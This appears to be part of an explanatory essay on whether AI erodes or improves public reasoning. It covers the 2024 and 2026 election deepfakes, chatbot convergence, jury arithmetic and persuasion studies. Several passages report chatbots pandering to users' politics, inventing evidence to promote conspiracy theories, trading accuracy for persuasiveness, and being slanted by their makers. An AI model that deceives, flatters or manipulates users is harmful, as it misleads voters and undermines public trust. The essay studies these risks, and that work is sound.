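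Mercier's argument is a reason to doubt that AI will fool whole populations, but it is less reassuring about trust. If people's most common mistake is already to reject true information, fakes that make them more suspicious will make it worse. In Seger's example, a person ignores a genuine warning of a nuclear strike out of distrust rather than gullibility. Simon and Altay expect people to respond to fakes by relying more on sources they know rather than by doubting everything, though a small German experiment they cite suggests the opposite.

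The evolutionary argument is also about human speakers, whom listeners could punish for lying. A network of automated accounts has no reputation to lose. That gives people a reason to ignore unknown accounts, as many do, but ignoring them doesn't help when the accounts imitate someone people trust.

### The record of past alarms

The history of media technology gives some support to Barnes's view that most past alarms about public reasoning were mistaken. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, describe several cases in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In 1912, when photo retouching was still fairly new, a bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent. It died in the Senate. In 2019, OpenAI held back the most capable versions of GPT-2, an early language model,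 partly because people might use them to produce misinformation. When Meta released a far more powerful model, LLaMA, in 2023, news outlets again warned of a flood of misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no evidence that anyone had used LLaMA or any other language model to persuade voters on a large scale. Simon and Altay add that people once feared that radio would allow mass manipulation and that Photoshop would leave the public unable to tell real images from fake ones.

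This record is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the danger. However, people who think alarms are usually false chose the examples, so they are not a random sample. Some warnings may also have helped prevent the predicted harm, since people learned to question photographs partly because others warned them. Simon and Altay accept that concern about AI may have contributed to the mild outcome in 2024.

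The warnings that proved wrong were also mostly about sudden, dramatic harm. A moderate decline of the kind Kokotajlo expected could have followed one of these technologies without anyone being able to identify it afterwards. That doesn't make such a decline likely, but the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence against a modest effect than against a large one.

### Harm from the alarm itself

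Sceptics also argue that warnings about AI can cause the distrust they describe. If voters hear repeatedly that AI is corrupting elections, they may doubt a fair result or decide that voting is pointless. Simon and Altay cite a survey study of the 2024 US election in which four in five respondents had some worry about AI's role in misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. The link could run either way, since worried people may seek out such news. People also tend to think that others are more easily fooled than they are, so a voter who has never seen a deepfake can still lose trust in other voters.

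The same thing could happen with the halted training run if an engineer leaked a genuine recording of managers discussing the failed safety test. Legislators who had heard for years that any recording may be fake would have an excuse to ignore it, and the company could easily deny that it was real. Simon and Altay regard this liar's dividend as a real risk, but they doubt that AI adds much to ordinary lying, because whether a denial works depends mostly on whether the audience already trusts the person making it.

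If people are as hard to persuade as the sceptics say, news stories about deepfakes should not change their outlook much either. Simon and Altay acknowledge this and say they do not want to exaggerate the effects of alarm, which they expect to be small compared with those of the factors that have lowered trust in institutions for decades. One study they cite found that alarming coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in printed news, which may be an improvement. They also concede that overreacting to AI could do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

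### The elections of 2024

To test the fears about 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's collection of known uses of AI to create political content in that year's elections around the world. For each case, they judged whether somebody had meant to deceive and, if so, what it would have cost to make similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

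Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign in 22 of the 78, and in 19 of those they seemed to want better campaign material rather than to mislead voters. A Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed, and told voters he was doing so. In Venezuela, journalists had AI avatars present the news to protect themselves from government retaliation. The other 39 cases were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. In one of the best known, a robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, which a human impersonator could also have done.

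Other counts of AI content from the period were also low. In India, fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages that researchers examined contained any. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases in the British general election. Meta said that AI accounted for less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's elections. Simon and Altay conclude from figures like these that AI had no strong, measurable effect on the elections, though they do not rule out subtler effects. They argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, there would be traces, such as unexplained gaps between polls and results.

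The 78 cases are limited as evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries, and a German Marshall Fund list that began earlier had 133. Such lists also over-represent fakes that somebody noticed and are likely to miss AI-written posts that passed as human. Sorting cases by intent classes a chatbot's wrong answer about an election as non-deceptive, although it could mislead a voter as badly as a lie.

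The cost comparison works best for single fakes. Without AI, one fake might cost $300, but a thousand different ones would cost $300,000. With AI, all thousand might cost almost nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI does not make it any cheaper to get people to look at the fakes.

A more basic problem is that an election is a poor test of slow damage, because it shows only which candidate people preferred on one day. A country could elect the same government it would have elected without AI, even as its citizens became less willing each year to believe a genuine recording or a safety warning. The evidence from 2024 is therefore strong evidence against the worry that AI deceives voters on a large scale, but much weaker evidence against the gradual loss of trust that Forethought and Seger describe.

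Others objected that 2024 was a poor guide because the tools were too weak and campaigns too cautious. "We've only seen the tip of the iceberg," Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). She said that anyone who thought the danger had passed needed to wake up, because the technology was improving and politicians were getting more comfortable with it.

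### The US midterms of November 2026

Linzer was right that AI content would increase. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads that campaigns and outside groups had made or enhanced with AI by early September 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the project had found 220 by mid-October, with spending on them above $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project called its total "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put spending at $187 million and reported that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

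Some of the ads were deceptive. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described one from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, in which James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, seems to look into the camera, call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, and then add, "So true." Talarico never filmed it. Tuquero's *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (2026) found that a conservative nonprofit group ran other AI ads that distorted his words and positions. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI.

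Voters could not rely on chatbots to check a suspicious clip. Between February and August, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but Ahmed reports that most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. Simon and Altay had hoped that better detection tools would help protect the public.

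Even so, Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology.

The result gives the sceptics some support. Campaigns had better tools than in 2024 and spent thousands of times more on AI ads, but the side that used the ads most did badly. The spending also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution. The $137 million spent on 220 ads in October comes to more than $600,000 an ad. If the ads were as cheap to make as the fakes of 2024, nearly all of that money must have gone on getting people to see them.

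But Talarico's victory shows only that the ads did not beat him; they may still have affected his share of the vote. Without them, he might have won by more, or by less if they annoyed people. Finding out would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the ads. If ordinary campaign advertising changes almost nobody's vote, as Kalla and Broockman found, an AI ad that changes nobody's vote has done about as well as any other. Its failure is weak evidence about AI in particular, and even weaker evidence about chatbots that people consult for months.

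The midterms also leave open the question of slow damage. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported experts' concern that voters would fall for fakes and also begin to doubt what is real. The Texas Tribune (2026) carried a similar warning that AI videos would desensitize voters in the long term. Election results cannot confirm or refute these predictions. A better test would be to show genuine footage of Talarico to Texans who had seen many of the fakes and to Texans who had seen none, then compare how many in each group believed it.

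## The argument that AI will leave the public better informed

Simon and Altay expect AI to change people's beliefs very little. Other writers expect a larger and mostly welcome change. The British philosopher Dan Williams made this case in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Editors, producers and academics once had great influence over which views reached a large audience. Williams argues that social media weakened that influence, and that views these groups had kept at the margins, including conspiracy theories and quack science, found a following. Chatbots have the opposite effect, he says, because their answers lean heavily towards expert opinion. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his central claim that social media has been "a democratising technology" while large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are "a technocratising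 force".

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes "diverging" communication technologies, which leave people with more varied pictures of reality, from "converging" ones, which bring those pictures closer together. The printing press was diverging because it spread Lutheran ideas faster than the Church could suppress them and let scholars compare texts and notice contradictions. Television was converging in the mid-1960s, when 90 percent of the American sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts. With so few competitors, no network gained much by standing out, and all three relied on official sources.

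Matthews thinks chatbots are a converging technology, one that gives people with different views similar accounts of the facts. In January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. Users of Musk's social network, X, asked its chatbot, Grok, what video of the shooting showed. Grok's answer contradicted Musk, and Matthews reports that other companies' chatbots gave similar answers. Musk's admirers and critics could therefore get much the same answer from almost any chatbot. That answer could still be wrong, because similar models can make the same mistakes.

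### Why chatbots might favour accuracy

Matthews's main reason is that chatbots give different users similar answers. AI companies train their models on very similar collections of text, so the models describe the world in similar ways. Each chatbot also answers a new question in roughly the same way for everyone until the user gives it some context, whereas a social media feed selects different material for each user. Few people give a chatbot enough context to change its answers much.

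AI companies also have a commercial reason to make their models accurate. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) explains that a social media company earns as much from attention to a flat-earth video as from attention to an astronomy lecture, whereas AI companies mainly want to sell useful work, and a law firm won't pay for a model that misreports cases. It would be hard to build a model that is accurate for lawyers but flattering to everyone else, because adding bias in one place tends to make the model worse elsewhere. When Musk tried to make Grok less "woke", it began calling itself "MechaHitler", and he abandoned the attempt. Hanania (2026) adds that few customers choose products for their politics. For example, a right-wing alternative to Amazon failed to catch on because Republicans also wanted fast delivery.

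Williams also thinks chatbots make better advocates for experts than experts do. They can answer a person's particular doubts at any hour, without losing patience and "without such status threats", a phrase quoted in Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media*. For example, a man who believes that a company staged its safety test might concede a point to a chatbot in private that he would never concede to a professor in front of his friends. Some experiments are consistent with this view. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that result among British adults.

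Hvylya's *Philosopher Explained How LLMs Could Undo the Damage of a Decade* quotes Williams calling the argument "highly speculative" and admitting that it rests mainly on his own use of chatbots. He expects an effect only "at the margin", and thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism.

The commercial reason could also weaken. In 2026 OpenAI announced tests of advertising in the free version of ChatGPT, and Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* warns that AI companies may come to profit from manipulating users on behalf of advertisers. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants ChatGPT to start from a middle position but let users push it a long way, so that it could be "super woke" for one person and conservative for another. Matthews could still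 be right if most people leave the settings alone, unless chatbots learn users' politics from their conversations and adapt to them automatically.

### Burn-Murdoch's test

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, tried to measure the effect in March 2026. Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* describes the method. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political opinions, and had Grok, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek discuss each one several times with simulated users. Half the users had no stated politics, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched users with chatbots using polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

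Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, and the other three steered them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. On average, all four chatbots moved simulated hardliners on both sides away from the extremes, even when they had information about the user's politics. They also almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism. Burn-Murdoch found that these beliefs are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

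But the test measured chatbots' answers, not changes in people's opinions, because the users were language models too. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new position by giving the user's starting opinion a weight of 80 percent and the chatbot's response a weight of 20 percent. A user who starts at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 and gets an answer at 50 therefore moves to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82. Under this formula, any user more extreme than the chatbot must move towards the middle. If real people gave the chatbot a weight of only 2 percent, the same user would move less than one point, and someone who found the answer irritating might move the other way.

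Burn-Murdoch based the 20 percent figure on research into persuasion. Rosen-Birch objects that the chatbots in this research were instructed to persuade people, while ordinary chatbots are not. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, also questions the scale. It argues that the survey questions exaggerate the gap between the parties, so that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. A move towards the centre of such a scale may not make people's views more moderate, let alone more accurate.

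These objections don't undermine the finding that the chatbots' own answers were less extreme than those of many Americans, but even that may depend on the conversation. *AI Pandering* studied conversations in which simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, revealing their politics only indirectly over several turns. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations and recommended different news sources to users with different politics.

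Real requests give firmer evidence that chatbots agree with each other. The economist Thomas Renault and colleagues collected about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. According to Vox, the two chatbots agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. Grok, when accessed through its developer interface, also agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, though that result does not cover the version that replies to people on X. Both chatbots judged Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats', so Musk's politics did not determine Grok's verdicts. However, these users had chosen to ask, and most people may absorb political claims without checking them.

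### What convergence does to a group's judgment

A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, helps show when agreement is useful. Suppose a group votes on a question with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether the model in the halted run broke into outside computers. If each voter judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

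Take 101 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, so its reliability is the sum of the chances of exactly 51 correct votes, exactly 52, and so on up to 101:

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The sum is about 0.84. A crowd whose members are each barely better than a coin toss therefore reaches the right answer about 84 percent of the time, because their mistakes tend to cancel out.

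If all 101 voters ask the same adviser and vote as it recommends, they all make the same mistakes. Those mistakes no longer cancel out, so the group is exactly as reliable as the adviser. An adviser that is right 95 percent of the time improves the group's decisions, but one that is right 80 percent of the time makes them worse, even though it is far more reliable than any individual voter and each voter has good reason to consult it.

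The number of followers also matters. If only 10 voters follow the 80 percent adviser and the other 91 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 87 percent of the time, which is better than the independent crowd. With 20 followers, this falls to 82 percent. With 40, it falls to 80 percent, because a block of 40 identical votes almost always decides the result. A chatbot could therefore improve a society's judgment while a minority relies on it, then worsen that judgment as more people do, even if the chatbot's accuracy stays the same.

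Real voters already follow parties, broadcasters and friends rather than judging independently, so even without a chatbot their majority is often right much less than 84 percent of the time. If most people share a false belief, the theorem implies that the majority is less reliable than a single voter. When each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time. Williams and Matthews's argument is strongest on subjects like vaccines, where errors are widespread and experts know the answer. Convergence on the chatbot's view helps only if the chatbot is more reliable than the majority would have been without it.

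### Errors about voting

Chatbots get some voting rules wrong, though the subject should be easy for them because the right answers are official and public. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, a month before the US midterms, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

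Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface rather than the public website. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Other tests gave better or worse figures, depending on what they counted as an error. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12 percent of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16 percent were unclear or left out something useful. In two answers, Meta's Muse Spark gave the date of election day as November 4, a day late. CyberScoop described tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which two models' error rates had dropped to zero, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete almost nine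 times out of ten.

Whether chatbots leave voters worse informed depends on where those voters would otherwise have looked, as well as on the error rate. A chatbot that is right 86 percent of the time may help someone who would have asked a neighbour who knew no more than they did, but it leaves someone who would have checked the state's election website worse informed. The cause of the errors is more worrying for decisions about AI than the error rate. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that voting rules differ among 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions and change with each election. A model that learned last year's rules can therefore repeat them convincingly when they no longer apply. News of an alarming AI safety test would be even more recent, and people would have no official page where they could check it.

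### Questions without an answer key

AI has improved fastest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A company can have a model write thousands of programs, run them all, and train the model to produce more like the ones that worked. It can't test whether a six-month pause in AI development would make people safer, because nobody can run both futures and compare them. Training on such questions relies more on people's opinions of the answers, and people may prefer an answer that merely sounds wise. Forethought's worry about plausible but wrong text is most serious for these questions. In the case of the halted run, a good model could read the test records in minutes and help establish whether the intrusion was real, but it would have no comparable advantage in judging whether a rival country would use the pause to catch up.

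When chatbots do well on questions people can check, people may also trust them too much on questions they can't. Hanania argues that people who rely on a chatbot as a study partner, nurse and travel agent will find it hard to stop trusting it when they ask about politics. He counts this as a benefit because he expects the political answers to be good. But people would still trust those answers if they were inaccurate.

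Williams's argument also applies less well to advanced AI. He expects chatbots to draw public opinion towards expert consensus, such as the consensus on vaccine safety, but experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI could become and what governments should do. A chatbot can still help by describing the disagreement fairly, and a legislator who understood it would be better prepared than most. But which experts the chatbot presented, and in what order, would depend largely on how the company had trained its model.

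### When the experts are wrong

Even where a consensus exists, it may be mistaken, as Williams acknowledges. Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus* recounts his comparison of chatbots to a proposal the journalist Walter Lippmann made a century ago, that official bureaus of experts should assemble the facts for citizens and governments. Williams thinks chatbots have nearly fulfilled that plan and share its weakness, because expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and a society that relies on it may lose the variety of views that would expose its errors.

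Matthews's own example illustrates the danger. The television networks of the 1960s gave Americans a shared but slanted picture of reality. In 1961 the head of CBS dismissed the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. Smith could have made the same remarks without trouble a few years later, but in the meantime viewers heard less of an argument that turned out to be right.

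For decades, the idea that advanced AI might escape human control was a fringe view. A chatbot that reflected the expert opinion of 2005 would probably have dismissed it. A public that took all its views from that chatbot would have been slower to consider the idea, whether or not it is correct. The next important warning about AI may also start with a few people whom most experts ignore.

### A few companies as advisers to everyone

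Chatbots have political leanings, and a handful of companies control the most popular ones. Researchers gave several widely used models a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 election, and all of them tended to favour certain parties when asked how to vote, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Newspapers have leanings too, but a country has many newspapers, and their owners' errors partly offset one another.

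The jury example shows how much that variety helps. Suppose that the 101 voters split almost equally among three advisers, each right 80 percent of the time, whose mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least two advisers are, which happens about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If the advisers always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. The similarity between models that Matthews finds reassuring therefore also makes a second chatbot a poor check on the first.

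That weakness is greatest when users ask about the AI companies themselves. A company could train its chatbot to present licensing laws or a halt to training slightly unfavourably. It could also do this by accident if the employees who judge the answers share its outlook. A user might notice a slant on tax policy by comparing Grok with Gemini, but the comparison might not reveal a slant on whether governments should restrict AI companies, because all the makers could have the same interest. Burn-Murdoch's topics came from a general political survey, so his test provides little evidence about this kind of bias. Roper similarly argues that AI companies have much less interest than news organisations in challenging the powerful.

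Commercial incentives give the public some protection, since a company caught slanting its AI's answers about its own regulation would lose customer trust that it needs. They give less protection against a slant too small for customers to notice.

### Tools that help people check

Forethought's hopes rest less on chatbots that give people the right conclusions than on tools that help them reach their own. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes around twenty. Several would bear directly on the halted training run:

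- Provenance tracing would let anyone who sees a claim call up where it came from and how well supported it is. A legislator could find out whether a leaked recording of the company's managers came from the company at all.
- "Ambient superforecasting" would answer a question about the future with a probability as good as those of the best human forecasters. Officials could ask how likely the model was to break into outside computers again.
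- Automated deep briefings would collect the facts that a decision-maker needs. If the company had buried the key finding in forty technical reports, a briefing could bring it to the top.
- Confidential verification systems would act as trusted intermediaries, so that the company could prove what happened in the test without handing its trade secrets to the government.

Most of these tools do not yet exist in the form Forethought describes, and it calls them early sketches, but some have partial forerunners. Users on X can already add context to misleading posts through community notes, and Forethought would like the same for everything online. Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed record of an image's origin, but many images have none. Chatbots can already search the web and write a briefing with sources, though an official would still have to check it. Researchers have also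 built AI forecasting systems. Confidential verification of a frontier training run remains mostly a proposal.

If such tools worked, they could avoid the main drawback of convergence. In the jury example, raising each voter's accuracy from 55 to 60 percent while keeping the voters independent would raise the majority's reliability from 84 to about 98 percent. An adviser that everyone followed would have to be right about 98 percent of the time to match that. This assumes that people use the tools to examine different evidence and form their own judgments, since if everyone accepted the same provenance tool's result, they would again be following a single adviser.

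Forethought also gives two general reasons for optimism. AI can do mental work more cheaply and quickly than people, and it can spread knowledge that now stays within specialist communities. One commenter on Forethought's article thinks the larger gain would come from routine checking that people can do but rarely have time for, such as tracing a claim back through ten reports to the experiment behind it. Such checking would help even in fields where AI has no special insight.

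Easy checking would help some people more than others. Forethought expects unequal access to the best AI systems, which would favour those who want to mislead others. A tool can also help people find an accurate answer only if they want one. The same commenter suspects that not wanting one is most of the problem, because people who feel threatened tend to repeat whatever shows loyalty to their own side. A legislator who has already promised to oppose the halt could have a tool that shows where every document came from and never use it.

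## What experiments show chatbots do to beliefs and reasoning

Experiments can measure some of the effects chatbots have on the people who use them. Most experiments on persuasion follow a similar design. Researchers recruit people online and ask how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person either to talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to join a comparison group, which often chats with an AI about something neutral such as travel. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. If agreement now averages 60 among those who heard the argument and 50 in the comparison group, the conversation had an effect of 10 points.

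### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments of this kind, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and later published in *Science*. 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points. Talking to a chatbot changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

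Hackenburg and colleagues then measured how much various changes added to the effect. Post-training, in which companies further train a model to shape its answers after it has already been trained on vast amounts of text, mattered more than the model's size.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Later version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
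| Software that picks the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

The software in the third row was a second model, trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's opinion. It made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group campaigning against a halt to a training run would therefore not need a leading company's model or have to get past its safeguards.

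Personalization made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the user's opinion, the user's written reasons for it and up to nine personal details such as age and party, but no method added more than a point. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that other studies conflict, partly because researchers mean different things by personalization. A chatbot might also learn far more about someone over a year of daily use than these models were given.

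Elections ought to be a harder test of chatbots' persuasiveness, since voters already have loyalties. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Almost 6,000 people took part. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The smaller American figure fits the sceptics' view that firm loyalties protect people from persuasion. But many participants shifted even though they knew, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, that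 the chatbot would try to persuade them.

Newer models have also proved more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. On political issues, the AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points. Champion debaters, who chose the issues and could win cash prizes, moved it by 8, professional canvassers by 7 and members of the public by 5. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

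The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI replied with almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it no longer outperformed debaters who had trained against it. The result is also limited because the experiment took place in text, between strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers. A doctor or a friend whom the listener already trusts might do better.

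### More claims, fewer of them true

A chatbot that persuades by giving many facts could leave people better informed if the facts are right. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81 percent of the claims they checked were broadly accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

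The researchers also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. The effect would rise from an average of 9 points to 16, or to more than 26 among people who started out opposed. The chatbot would make 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of 6, and 30 percent of them would be inaccurate instead of 16 percent. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot in the study.

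How persuasive a chatbot was depended on how many claims it made, and whether they were true didn't seem to matter. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Simon and Altay suspected that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying accurate facts. This evidence supports the idea that they persuade by supplying claims, but not that the claims need to be accurate.

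Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people felt the persuader had made things up (0.05, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). This is a problem for Mercier's account of open vigilance, because few people know enough about, say, housing statistics to notice a wrong figure among the 37 or so claims the AI made in a typical conversation. The participants had no particular reason to look anything up, though, and someone with more at stake might check.

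### Correcting false beliefs, and spreading them

Much of this research grew out of an attempt to correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* in which about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop remained two months later. Belief hardly changed among people who had discussed something else. Many researchers had thought that such beliefs met psychological needs and that evidence could not shift them. Later trials have mostly confirmed the result.

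The method also works on new rumours, but it does not always raise trust in the official explanation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes tests in the days after the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and after the killing of Charlie Kirk. Talking to the chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the shootings. It also raised trust in the official explanation in the Kirk study, but had no detectable effect on that trust in the Trump study, perhaps because there was no clear official explanation yet. If news of the halted training run leaked before the government had explained its order, a chatbot might reduce belief in conspiracy theories about it but leave people without another explanation to believe.

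The same technique can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed as an open question whether AI systems are equally good at producing true and false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Restoring OpenAI's normal safeguards made little difference, as belief still rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger than those who heard the case against, and their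 trust in AI rose slightly more.

Some results are more encouraging than the averages. Large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory. Of the people who heard the case against, 16 percent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case in favour. When Costello and colleagues told the misled participants the truth and had a chatbot rebut its earlier false claims, belief fell below its starting level. But the experiment provided this correction immediately, and people misled by a chatbot at home may never get one.

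When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracies by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its ability to reduce belief hardly changed. It could still mislead by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, which fact-checkers find hard to counter because each statement is correct.

Newer models differed sharply. Even with explicit permission to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy in only 21 percent of conversations and mostly argued against it. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88 to 97 percent. How much false belief chatbots can spread therefore depends partly on companies' choices, which can change with the next release.

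Most people who ask a chatbot about politics are using one that hasn't been told to deceive them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (which also appeared as *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*) reports a test of this more ordinary use, in which 2,858 British people researched subjects such as immigration, climate change and vaccines with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be persuasive.

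This is good evidence against the fear that switching from search engines to chatbots makes people ignorant. The institute estimates that 13 percent of eligible British voters used chatbots to look up something relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. But the study used models of that period, in short sessions, on well-documented subjects. It also doesn't cover people who pick up a chatbot's view of an issue in passing, without setting out to research anything.

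### From a paid conversation to ordinary life

Nearly all these results come from paid participants, the weakness that Simon and Altay pointed out. In ordinary life, people can close the chat, forget what they heard or talk to someone who disagrees.

Much of a chatbot's persuasive effect fades within months. In the 2025 study, roughly 40 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, researchers contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of the human persuaders had disappeared. This fading would protect a country that spent a year debating a treaty on AI, but it would offer little protection if a legislature had to vote within a week on whether to uphold an order halting a training run. No one knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the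 effect.

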